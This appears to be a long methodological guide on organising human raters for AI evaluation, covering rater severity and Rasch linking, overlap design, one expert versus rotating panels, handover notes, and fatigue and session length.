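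Keeping some raters through each rotation makes scores comparable only if those raters' standards stay the same. If one rater stays, a change in that person's standard looks the same as a change in the system. If three stay, one who drifts will stand out from the other two, but if all three drift together, you can detect it only with anchor items. Replacing two raters in a panel of four is therefore risky, because the two who stay may disagree about whether the system has improved.

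Exam programs can't always stagger, because the people who score one year's exam may not be there the next time. In that case, the new raters rescore papers from the earlier exam. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) studied how to design this check. AI teams can do the same if they save old model outputs.

### Estimating each rater's severity

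Rotation cancels out differences in severity between raters, but measuring those differences requires *linking*, which means having raters score some of the same outputs. Suppose Raters 1 and 2 score one batch and Rater 1 averages 0.2 lower, while Raters 2 and 3 score another batch and Rater 2 averages 0.3 lower. Rater 1 must be about 0.5 more severe than Rater 3, although they have never scored the same output.

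The many-facet Rasch model does this for everyone at once. A common form is:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τₖ

- Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score just below it. The left side is the logarithm of their ratio, in units called logits.
- θₙ is the quality of output n.
- δᵢ is the difficulty of criterion i, since it may be harder to score well on accuracy than on fluency.
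- ρⱼ is the severity of rater j.
- τₖ is how hard it is to move from score k − 1 to score k, whatever the output.

For example, an output might have a quality of 1.0, the criterion a difficulty of 0.2, and the step from 3 to 4 a τ of 0. For a strict rater with a severity of 0.5, the right side is 0.3, so a 4 is about 1.35 times as likely as a 3. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the right side is 1.3, so a 4 is about 3.7 times as likely as a 3. The software finds the values of θ, δ, ρ and τ that best explain the scores.

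Some versions of the model share τ among all raters, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) did when it fitted the model separately to human and AI raters of summaries. Other versions give each rater a separate set of steps, which can reveal a rater who rarely scores outside the middle of the scale but requires more data. *New Publication* (Xiao, 2026), which summarizes a study by Xiao, Patz and Wilson, reports that a simpler model with fixed thresholds often does better when scores are sparse.

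The predictions depend only on differences between the terms, so adding 1 to every output's quality and 1 to every rater's severity doesn't change them. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero point, for example by setting the first rater's severity to zero. If every rater then becomes more lenient by the same amount, the model will attribute the higher scores to better outputs. Like rotation, it misses a shift that all raters share.

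*L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems support language teaching, used a simpler correction. It estimated an average offset for each rater and left everything else, including item quality, in the error term. Riley and colleagues weakly recommend another simple correction, which is to subtract each rater's mean and divide by their standard deviation. This helped most when the assignment was poor. But if a rater has scored only a bad system, subtracting that rater's mean makes the system look average.

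### When the scores cannot separate raters from systems

Suppose Raters 1 and 2 score only System A, and Raters 3 and 4 score only System B.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3.2 | |
| Rater 2 | 3.4 | |
| Rater 3 | | 3.8 |
| Rater 4 | | 4.0 |

System B may be 0.6 points better, or the systems may be equally good and Raters 3 and 4 more lenient by 0.6. Both explanations fit all four averages exactly, as does any mixture of the two. We can tell that Rater 2 is 0.2 more lenient than Rater 1, but we can't compare either of them with Rater 3, even with more scores from the same plan.

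Measurement specialists call these separate groups *disconnected subsets*. Winsteps' *Subset reconnection* gives an example in which two judges rate Anne, Betty and Chris, and two other judges rate David, Edward, Fred and George. It's impossible to determine from these ratings whether a high score reflects ability or a lenient pair of judges. The program still prints an estimate for everyone, but infinitely many other sets of estimates would fit equally well. The standard errors and fit statistics look normal, so an analyst who overlooks the warning about subsets may not notice the problem.

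Ordinary scoring plans easily produce this problem. A reader's question published by JALT, the Japan Association for Language Teaching, described a speech contest in which a school divided 51 students among three rooms, each with its own three judges, and gave prizes to the three highest scorers. When the results were analyzed later, the software warned of three disjoint subsets, so some of the winners may have won because their judges were more lenient.

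After the scoring is over, the analyst can join the groups only by assuming that the two sets of raters are equally severe on average, or that the work they scored was equally good on average. Specialists call this group anchoring, though it has nothing to do with anchor items. Linacre considers such assumptions partly arbitrary, because some examinees will gain and others lose. An AI team whose raters each stayed with one system can't use the second assumption, because the team is trying to find out how good the systems are.

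*Group anchoring* also gives better estimates of the people being scored than of the raters. In simulations and in ratings of 75 high-school musical performances by 13 raters, *Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) found that it generally ordered students about as well as partly connected designs did, but its estimates of the raters were less stable.

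A disconnected plan can still support a comparison between systems. For their Chinese translations, Riley and colleagues used two panels of three raters that had no documents in common. This makes the two panels' severity hard to compare, but each panel scored all 13 systems, so neither could favor one system merely by being lenient. For German, they rotated seven raters through overlapping panels: A, B and C scored the first group of documents, B, C and D the second, and so on until the rotation returned to A.

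A team can find most gaps in the schedule before rating starts by making up scores that follow it and running them through the software. Winsteps recommends doing this and also analyzing the real scores as they arrive, while the team can still move raters between panels. In *L2-Bench*, only 60% of items reached the target of three raters, which ruled out some of the planned statistics. The researchers now advise releasing items in batches and holding back each batch until the previous one has enough ratings.

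### How much overlap is enough

Scoring an output a second time uses a rating that could have gone to a new output. With a fixed number of ratings, Riley and colleagues got more stable rankings by scoring each document once than by scoring half as many documents twice. Single scoring suits a team that only wants a ranking and has every rater scoring every system. A team that wants to know which raters are strict needs different raters to score some of the same outputs.

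A rotation schedule may not need many ratings to keep scores comparable. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* compares three plans for having 12 judges rate 96 essays, three from each of 32 students. If every judge reads every essay, they make 1,152 ratings. A plan with partial overlap takes 180. The smallest plan takes 96, with one judge reading each essay. It still puts everyone on one scale because each student's three essays go to three different judges, but its estimates are much less precise.

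In *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, Wind and Jones (2018) simulated large scoring programs and found that estimates of examinees and tasks changed little when raters shared less work. Estimates of the raters were also fairly robust, but more sensitive to the reduction. A team can therefore get usable system scores with less overlap than it needs to judge whether a rater is too strict.

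Wind and Jones (2019), in *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects*, detected raters' errors in all three types of incomplete plan they tested, but how well each statistic worked depended on the plan, the kind of error and the share of raters who made it. Wind, Jones and Grajeda (2023), in *Does Sparseness Matter*, compared the Rasch model with generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among sources such as raters and tasks. In sparse data, central tendency and bias were easier to see with the Rasch model than with generalizability theory.

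*Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* (Uto, 2020) is the most useful source on how many raters and tasks two rounds of testing should share. Linacre had suggested at least five of each. Uto simulated two rounds that shared some raters and some tasks, to find how few would work as well as having both rounds on the same scale from the start.

| Size of each round | Possible ratings missing | Shared raters plus shared tasks needed |
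|---|---|---|
| 100 examinees, 10 raters | 80% | about 6 |
| 1,000 examinees, 20 raters | 80% | about 10 |
| 1,000 examinees, 20 raters | 90% | about 12 |

In the large simulations, sharing only one task was never enough, even with ten shared raters, so raters and tasks were not interchangeable in these totals. An AI team that keeps its panel but changes all its prompts between January and April may therefore have a weaker link between the two sets of scores than it thinks. When Uto let about half of the shared raters and tasks drift slightly in a fully scored test, the link required one or two more shared raters or tasks. All these figures are probably optimistic, because Uto used the same kind of model to generate the scores and to analyze them.

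The arrangement of the overlap also matters. *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music* arranged 99 raters in a ring. Each scored four music samples, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next. A ring connects all the raters with only a few ratings from each, but comparisons between distant raters pass through many links. If every link has the same independent error, the comparison between Rater 1 and Rater 50 is about five times as uncertain as the comparison between neighbors.

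A *linking set*, a small batch that everyone scores, avoids these long chains. In *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) found that a linking set gave the smallest errors when most examinees had only one rater. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* also recommends a set that most or all raters score. When two raters scored every examinee, DeMars and colleagues found that results were slightly more precise if each rater shared many examinees with two partners than if each shared one examinee with each of many partners. Changing partners every week or two is therefore probably better than changing with every output.

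The set of performances that all raters score can be small. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, Myford (2000) had all the raters in a scoring session for an English speaking test score the same six tapes along with their usual work. Every subset of those tapes that Myford tried was enough to put all the raters and examinees on one scale. But very small sets are less dependable. In *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, which looked at practical medical exams, corrections based on two shared videos correlated at 0.85 on average with corrections based on four. The choice of videos also affected the results.

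Outputs in a linking set don't need reference scores, because the team uses them only to compare raters with each other. If experts assign them reference scores, the outputs can also serve as anchor items.

### Reranking OpenAI's summarizers

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies the Rasch model to ratings that OpenAI collected for a study of learning from human feedback. Fifteen trained raters gave 6,312 ratings to summaries of news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly versions of language models, plus human writers and a method that copied an article's first three sentences. Raters scored coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7.

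T5, which was trained on human-written summaries, had the highest raw average. Another model trained that way came second, and one trained with human feedback came third. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a statistical model with no term for raters, the human-feedback model moved up to second. Adding rater severity changed the order more drastically. The raters who had scored the human-feedback model were relatively severe, and one of them stayed close to the middle of the scale, which supports the explanation that the model's raw average had been too low.

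Still, the first change can't come from adjusting for rater severity, because the first model had no severity term. Many raters gave a lot of 7s, and converting such crowded scores into logits can reorder close competitors by itself. So only the difference between the two fitted models reflects the adjustment for raters.

The size of that difference is surprising because most raters had scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, the arrangement that made translation rankings more stable. Differences in rater severity should largely cancel out under that arrangement. The large change in rankings may come from the minority of uneven assignments, or from raters who were strict with some systems and not with others. It may also be noise, since some of the rater estimates are based on small samples.

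Another doubt arises because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each source of summaries, having been unable to estimate one that included all the sources as a term. Each model has its own zero point. Unless something ties the zero points together, part of the gap between two adjusted averages may come from where each model happened to put zero. Only 371 summaries had scores from two or more raters, so there was little direct overlap to link the models. There is also no outside standard to show which ranking is correct. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept, which seems right. It shows that the choice of analysis can change which source appears to rank first, but it doesn't establish that the new order is better.

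AI teams have good reason to take rater severity seriously. Large testing companies employ big pools of experienced raters, and some research has found few large rater effects there, while AI projects often hire small groups for temporary work. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* found that drift in essay scoring in one large exam program changed students' final scores by less than one point on scales that span 432 to 582 points. An AI team with five contractors can't assume that its scores are as stable.

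### Bringing in newcomers

New raters often join because there is a new system to score. They should still take a share of every system, and experienced raters should take a share of the new one. If only the new rater scores the new system, the plan is disconnected again, and nobody can separate the rater's severity from the system's quality.

It also helps to measure how severely newcomers score before their scores count. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) routinely has a second person score 5% of responses in large samples and 25% in small ones, according to its *Science Interrater Agreement*. It also uses responses from previous years to qualify new scorers during training. An AI team could give a newcomer 50 saved outputs that the whole panel has already scored, without showing the panel's scores, and estimate the newcomer's severity from the differences. For the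 first few weeks, the team could also have a second evaluator score more of the newcomer's assigned outputs than usual, and change who that evaluator is.

NAEP keeps notes on how each team handled unusual responses so that later trainers can apply the scoring guide in the same way. Such notes can also pass on the earlier team's blind spots. A team could have a new evaluator score one batch with only the rubric, then read the notes and score a second batch of similar difficulty. If the new evaluator's scores are much closer to the panel's on the second batch, the panel has been relying on rules that aren't in its rubric.

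## Spreading knowledge of the system across a team, or keeping one expert

A rater who reads hundreds of outputs learns things about the system that the scores don't record. Rotating the job should give more people this first-hand knowledge of how the system fails, so the team doesn't lose it when one person leaves. The argument is reasonable, but no study seems to have measured the effect in AI evaluation. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), which followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a teaching chatbot, notes that researchers know little about how teams involve experts. The closest measurements come from code review, in which programmers read each other's changes before the changes go into the product.

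### What people learn by reading outputs

Raters learn, among other things, a system's typical failures. Someone who has read a support assistant's conversations may know that it often tells customers their order has shipped without giving them a tracking link.

Raters also learn the reasons behind the rubric, which are harder to write down. Honeycomb, a company that makes software-monitoring tools, built an assistant that turns plain-English requests into database queries. Hamel Husain, a consultant on the project, describes in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (2024) how Honeycomb's expert, Phillip Carter, judged the queries. When one request asked for a count per hour, the assistant's query covered only a single hour. Carter failed the query because someone who asks for hourly counts wants to see a pattern across many hours. A newcomer whose rubric only required the query to match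 the request would have to guess how to judge this case.

Reading can also expose a fault in the test. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found several problems, including a grader that marked down 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after fixes to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive setup.

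Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on AI evaluation, argue in *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?* that this kind of intuition comes only from analyzing a system's failures, so companies should be very wary of outsourcing that analysis. If they are right, colleagues who see only an expert's scores won't develop the intuition either.

### Files that only one person knows

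Software teams have a similar problem when the only programmer who understands a file quits. Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, measured this danger by counting files at risk, meaning those that at most one developer still on the project knows. A developer counts as knowing a file if they have written or reviewed it.

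They took more than 80,000 past reviews from five projects and simulated what would have happened with different reviewers. They compared each rule for choosing reviewers with the real history on three measures: the number of files at risk, how much reviewers already knew about the files they reviewed, and how heavily the work fell on a few people.

Their preferred rule sent a change to an expert when several people already knew the files, and to someone still learning them when only one person did. The number of files at risk fell by 28%, ranging from 7% to 43% across projects. Expertise during review rose by 3%, and the concentration of work fell by 12%. Expertise could rise even though some reviews went to non-experts, because the rule sent better-known files to experts.

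Always choosing learners did much worse. Expertise fell by 41%, and files at risk rose by 71%, probably because many of the people who know least about a project don't stay long. Spreading knowledge of a file beyond two people added little.

An AI team could copy the preferred rule but assign outputs by task instead of by type of failure, since nobody knows what failure an output contains before reading it. Suppose a support assistant handles refunds and account security. Three raters have read many refund conversations, but only one has read any about security. The team can give refund conversations to whoever judges them best, but it should give some security conversations to a second rater, preferably one who will still be there next year.

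Adding a reviewer is safer than replacing one, because the expert still reads the change, but it takes more time. *The Cost vs the Benefit of Adding an Extra Code Reviewer* (2026) simulated adding a reviewer to changes in files that only one person, or nobody, still knew. Doing this for every such change cut the turnover risk by 82% on average but required an extra review for 16.6% of all changes. A more selective rule cut the number of files at risk by 42% and required an extra review for only 1.9%. For an AI team that scores 1,000 outputs a month, the same percentages would mean 166 second readings under the first rule and 19 under the second, which would give roughly half the benefit. Nobody has checked whether the same trade-off holds for AI evaluation.

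### Reading is not always learning

Hajari and colleagues counted a reviewer as knowing a file as well as its author, which is generous. Programmers who work with coding agents can accept all of an agent's changes with one click, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) suggests that reviewing code the way people do now may never replace writing it as a way to understand it. People who rate AI outputs don't write them, so they can only learn by reading them. Even so, a rater who skims a transcript and clicks "pass" shouldn't count as knowing that part of the system.

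People also learn from talking to each other during code review. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code were about understanding it, compared with 17% of their comments on code written by AI agents. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that reviewers may approve an AI-written summary of a change instead of discussing the change with its author. A team that scores model-written summaries of its transcripts runs a similar risk, because the raters never see the failures themselves.

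### Giving each batch a named reader

Another reason for caution is that people don't always follow a simulated plan. In one of three randomized experiments at Meta described in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), the company wanted to move reviews away from its busiest programmers by recommending people with less work. A test on 1.2 million past reviews predicted that the top recommended reviewer's workload would fall by 73%. In a live trial with 28,000 people submitting code changes, it fell by 18%.

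Authors could choose from a list of five reviewers. When the person at the top had little work but also little relevant experience, they picked someone further down. The fall in files at risk may therefore be smaller than 28% in any team whose members can turn down an assignment. If human evaluators choose their own work, the security specialist may keep getting all the security conversations.

Rotation can also leave nobody responsible. Authors at Meta sometimes ask a whole team to review a code change, and each member may assume that a colleague will do it. Psychologists call this the *bystander effect*. In a trial with 12,500 authors, Rigby and colleagues had software randomly pick one of the three most suitable reviewers for half of these requests and assign that person by name. Those changes spent 11.6% less time in review than the other half, whose requests were left as they were.

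Reviewers showed no sign of rushing, since the time they spent looking at each change didn't differ significantly between the groups. Changes that already had a named reviewer didn't slow down either. But the trial measured speed, so we don't know whether the reviewers found more defects.

Anthropic recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week. If the task is assigned to the whole team, it may well go undone in a busy week. A rotation schedule should name one person for each batch, even when several people could read it.

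### What to hand over

A new named reader needs more than the rubric. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products with language models. Thirteen described meetings or workshops to agree on what they were evaluating, but only six documented and shared their evaluation practices.

One participant had called such a meeting and found that the designers and product managers were talking about the user's experience while the AI engineers meant something very different. They settled on "groundedness", whether the customer's documents support an answer, partly because it was the option they objected to least. If the handover note contains only "we measure groundedness", the next rater won't know that the choice was a compromise or what the team gave up to reach it.

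A useful handover would include:

- Each known type of failure, with a few real outputs and the date somebody last saw it. Failures that a new version seems to have fixed should stay on the list, because they may return.
- Disputed cases, with the final ruling and the reason for it.
- Every change to the rubric, with its date, the reason, and whether raters rescored older outputs.
- Known faults in the test itself, such as a grader that rejects correctly rounded numbers.

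Husain and Shankar advise raters to label the same examples separately and then find the part of the rubric that caused each disagreement. The team adds a rule or an example and relabels the affected outputs. If the raters still disagree, an expert decides and records why.

New raters should probably treat past rulings as binding until the team overturns them. In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), participants marked which earlier cases applied to a new one. Accuracy improved significantly when the decision had to follow the rulings in those cases. When participants saw the same cases but could decide freely, they mostly did no better than with written rules. The team needs a way to overturn rulings, or one early mistake will bind every later rater.

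Written explanations help only if they are detailed enough, and Husain's standard is that a new employee should be able to understand them. A note such as "covers one hour, but the user needs at least ten to see an hourly pattern" meets this standard, unlike "bad query." The notes will still omit some knowledge, so he and Shankar also suggest asking the expert to think aloud while reviewing a handful of outputs. The newcomer should score a first batch with the rubric alone before getting the notes or the expert's commentary.

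### The case for one expert

Husain and Shankar recommend something close to the opposite of rotation. In *AI Evals*, a collection of answers to their students' questions, they advise most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one expert as a "benevolent dictator" who decides what counts as good. For a mental health chatbot, that might be a psychologist. The expert can take advice from others but makes the final decision.

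Keeping one expert saves time because the team doesn't have to settle conflicts between raters. Whenever the system changes significantly, the expert can start by spending 30 minutes reviewing 20 to 50 outputs. Husain and Shankar also suspect that a product has too broad a scope if it needs five specialists to judge one interaction. They make exceptions for larger organizations and for companies that work across several fields or cultures, and they describe their advice as opinions rather than universal truths.

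A lone expert's overall severity also cancels out when the team compares systems scored in the same period.

A single expert can still disagree with their own earlier judgments. Husain built an AI judge to copy Carter's verdicts at Honeycomb, and reading the judge's explanations made Carter realize that he had been inconsistent about certain edge cases. After three rounds of revision, the two agreed more than 90% of the time. Husain sees this as a benefit because the process made Carter's criteria clearer. But the agreement rate would also have risen if Carter had moved toward the judge, much as raters who work in pairs can come to agree with each other while drifting from the correct answer.

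### What a lone expert would miss

Anchor items and a second reader would each catch some of a lone expert's problems:

| Problem | Would anchor items catch it? | Would a second reader catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's standard drifts | Yes | Only if the reader's standard holds steady |
| The expert tires late in a session | Yes, if some items come late | Sometimes |
| The expert was too lenient from the start | Not if the expert set the reference scores | They would disagree, but someone must decide who is right |
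| The expert overlooks a kind of flaw | Only if somebody already knows about the flaw | Often |
| Developers tune the system to the expert's tastes | Rarely | Often |
| The expert leaves | No | Yes, if the reader has kept up |

Drift is the most serious problem for a team that tracks progress over months. A lone expert has no colleagues whose scores can be compared with their own, so anchor items are more important than they are for a panel. But if the expert also set the reference scores, the anchor items can show that the expert's standard has changed since then, but not whether it was right originally.

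Long experience with one system may make the expert more likely to miss some problems, as it seems to for returning inspectors. The second reader doesn't have to be another expert. Husain says he often finds problems in specialized products as an outsider, such as chatbots that get confused when people split one thought across several short text messages. In *Should product managers and engineers collaborate on error analysis?* (2025), he and Shankar note that engineers catch technical faults such as tool errors, while product managers catch confusing answers and missing features.

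Some flaws are visible only to particular users. A participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study recalled giving a chatbot to a young Black woman who found it patronizing, which nobody on the team had noticed. A lone expert from the same team would probably have passed those answers consistently.

### Choosing an arrangement

A team can keep one person in charge of the standard and still have several people read outputs. Anthropic tried various ways of maintaining its automated tests and found that it worked best when dedicated teams owned the core infrastructure while subject experts and product teams wrote most of the tasks and ran the evaluations. Human scoring could be divided the same way, with one expert ruling on disputes and others taking turns reading.

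Whether one expert's verdict is enough should depend on how subjective the task is. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently give it the same pass or fail. A team can check this by having two qualified people score the same 50 outputs. If they nearly always agree, one of them can do most of the scoring. If they disagree because the rubric is vague, the team should fix the rubric and try again. If they understand the rubric and still disagree, for example about whether an answer is condescending, a single verdict hides a real difference between users. The team then needs several raters who resemble those users and should report how their verdicts split.

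For a team of up to about five people with a fairly objective task and low stakes, one expert is a sensible choice. The expert should score some anchor items every month, and a colleague should read about 20 ordinary outputs. A larger team can rotate the scoring, and should once it has several products or any area that only one person understands. The simulations of code review suggest aiming for two people who know each area, since a third adds little.

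If a missed error could hurt someone, as it could in a medical summary, even a very small team should have a second qualified reader. That person should score a random sample without seeing the expert's verdicts, plus every output of the most dangerous kinds. The team sizes and sample sizes here are rough judgments, because nobody has compared these arrangements in AI evaluation.

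## Setting the length of rating sessions and breaks

A team also has to decide how long raters should work before they rest. The traditional answer is about half an hour, which comes from wartime research on radar. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) recounts that radar operators in the Second World War began to miss submarines after about 30 minutes and aircraft after about 45. The psychologist N. H. Mackworth reproduced the problem by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended 30-minute shifts for such work.

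Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*, and it has shaped work rules in fields other than radar. Regulations for cervical screening require a break every 10 to 15 minutes. European law limits airport staff to 20 minutes at a time inspecting X-ray images of bags, followed by a 10-minute break or a move to another position. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports that the airport limit probably came from laboratory studies like Mackworth's, since there was little research on X-ray screening itself.

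### Evidence that long sessions do harm

The study closest to AI rating, *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014), compared four work schedules for people scoring spoken answers on the TOEFL iBT, an English exam. The schedules differed in total scoring time per day and in how long raters worked without a break. The 72 raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers. The exam program had already set the scores for 5,446 of these, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as agreement.

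Raters on shorter shifts or shorter sessions were, on average, more accurate, consistent and productive. Of the four schedules, a six-hour day split into three two-hour sessions gave the best accuracy and consistency. Accuracy was high overall, and a comparison of four schedules can't show that two hours is the ideal session length. Still, the raters who did best worked for two hours without a break, four times as long as Mackworth advised.

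Food inspectors also find fewer violations as the day goes on. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, found that each successive inspection in an inspector's day produced 3.15% fewer violations. At that rate, the fifth inspection would produce about 12% fewer than the first. A further analysis showed that the decline wasn't due to inspectors leaving cleaner places until later. According to a news report on the study, Food Safety Magazine's *Research* (2018), the records covered 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors in three US states.

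Inspectors also cited 5.07% fewer violations when a visit risked running past the usual end of their workday. They may have been hurrying to get home, whether or not they were tired. Raters asked to finish a batch by five o'clock may likewise rush the last outputs and miss problems. Letting them leave the batch unfinished might help, but a longer break at three wouldn't.

The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, estimates that better scheduling could uncover 11% more violations. That figure combines the benefit of rest with an assumed doubling of a separate effect, in which inspectors look harder after visiting a place with poor hygiene.

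Hospital studies have also found changes within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a workshop where 197 radiologists read mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.74% of the cancer-free cases in the early morning but 71.70% in the late morning. The paper also cites an analysis of 117,402 reports drafted by trainee radiologists. The drafts generally became less similar to the final, supervisor-checked versions as each workday went on. Similarity recovered somewhat around lunch, but less so late in the week. Similarity is only a rough guide to accuracy, though, because a supervisor may rewrite a report for style.

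### A million mammograms

Routine breast screening gave a very different result from the workshop. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analyzed the decisions of 360 experts who read mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. For each decision, they counted how many women's images the expert had read since last pausing for at least 20 minutes. Screening found 8,761 cancers, and symptoms revealed another 2,046 within three years, so the researchers could count missed cancers as well as detected ones.

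The hit rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, did not change significantly over 200 cases. The experts did become faster, and they recalled fewer women for further tests:

| Position since the last break | Women recalled | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th case | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th case | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Most recalled women do not have cancer, so the drop in recalls was mostly a drop in false alarms. The researchers conclude that accuracy improved during a session. They attribute this to a change of threshold, with experts gradually spending less time searching each image and wanting more evidence before they recall someone, while d′ stays about the same.

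A higher threshold should also reduce hits, and the data are consistent with that. The researchers estimated that the odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five cases read, which compounds to about 8% over 200 cases, with a margin of error from roughly 21% lower to 3% higher. A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, found a 5% fall in detected cancers and a 19% fall in false alarms over the first 100 cases. The English estimate for 100 cases is close to the Norwegian one, a fall of about 4%, although the two studies reached different conclusions about whether experts miss more as they go on.

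The fall in recalls during a session could also have come from the order of the cases, if clinics happened to list higher-risk women first. The English data came from a trial in which two experts read the same list in opposite orders for about half the women. If case order had caused the fall, the expert who started at the bottom would have recalled more women as the session went on, but recalls fell for both experts. An AI team can run the same check by giving two raters one batch in opposite orders.

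Breaks partly undid the change. Experts recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day, and 4.7% after any pause of at least 20 minutes. Rested experts flagged more cases but did not clearly find more cancer. If people who rate AI outputs behave the same way, they will give worse scores to outputs they see just after a break than to identical outputs an hour later, which would put a system at a disadvantage if its outputs always came first in the session.

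### Why self-pacing may matter

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that they may have found no vigilance decrement because the experts in the English study controlled their own pace. A mammogram stayed on the screen until the expert had finished with it, and the experts mostly chose when to rest, whereas Mackworth's observers had only a moment to catch each jump of the clock hand. They also point to motivation, since a doctor looking for cancer cares more about the result than a volunteer watching a clock. They warn against assuming that the finding applies to other work, but think it is most likely to hold for other medical images that people read at their own pace.

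People who rate AI output usually set their own pace, as the mammogram readers did, so that study is probably a better guide for them than the clock test. But half of the mammogram readings took 36 seconds or less, and the record of a coding agent's work can take half an hour to read. A rater can finish a long record faster by skipping parts of it.

A trial in airport screening directly tested longer sessions. Airports insert pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags and record whether the screener notices, much as an AI team would use anchor items. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes the four-month trial, in which 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time while 19 others kept to about 20. The hit rates were almost identical, at 85.5% for the long sessions and 85.7% for the short ones.

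However, screeners in the long-session group could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 34.7 minutes on average. The trial therefore mostly compared 35-minute sessions with 20-minute ones. Screeners who answered a survey said the work became difficult after about 39 minutes, and the researchers suggest a limit of 30 to 40 minutes.

Screeners' hit rate fell over time only when they inspected many images per minute. Buser and colleagues describe an earlier airport study with the same result. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, or one every 11 seconds, their hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. At a slower pace, it held steady. AI raters who earn a fixed sum per label may push themselves to such a pace even without a quota.

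Breaks can be worthwhile even when they don't improve scores. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, a laboratory study of a 60-minute screening task, performance didn't decline whether or not screeners took breaks, but those who did felt less distress.

### Crowd workers who hold steady for months

Long-term data on crowd workers also suggest that people can repeat a simple task without getting much worse at it. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) studied workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Over three to nine months, they described parts of images, wrote questions about them, or checked other workers' questions and answers. Among those who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions. For checking, it rose from 88.1% to 89.0%, and each check took about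 25% less time.

These workers may have been steady because they could stop when tired. The data also show little about single sessions, because averaging over months would hide a dip in the third hour of every working day. The accuracy measure missed a decline in the work of about 7% of the people describing images, who fell back on stock phrases that would suit almost any picture but still counted as correct.

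The researchers judged accuracy by majority vote, which could have missed a shift shared by the whole crowd. They partly addressed this by having new workers vote again on 15,000 items six months later, and the decisions matched 99.3% of the time. The Chatbot Arena voters who became stricter had more room to change their standard, because they were deciding whether an answer was good enough, whereas whether a caption fits a picture is largely a matter of fact.

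Hata and colleagues found that a worker's first five tasks predicted the quality of their final tasks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. They suggest that a project can use fewer test questions once it has identified good workers. This may be safe for checking captions, but for judgments of helpfulness or tone, it would remove the best way to notice that a good rater has started rating differently.

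### Falling agreement in Setswana

A 2026 project in South Africa shows how hard it is to diagnose a decline without such test questions. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, three students labeled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, in seven batches of 500. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. As mentioned earlier, two of the students gave increasingly long runs of identical labels. These runs were most noticeable from the fifth batch, when agreement dropped sharply.

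The timing doesn't support carelessness from rushing as the explanation. The typical time per label fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but most of that speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about.

What did predict agreement was how close together in time the three students had labeled a tweet:

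| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The researchers suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy and interpret borderline cases similarly. They recommend that everyone finish a batch within 48 hours or label together in live online sessions.

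The near-perfect agreement may have another explanation. The tweets that the students labeled within a minute of each other may come largely from early batches, when the students had just finished training together. The average gap between their labels was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh, which ran close to the end of the semester. Recent training probably isn't the whole explanation, since agreement across the first batch was only 0.92.

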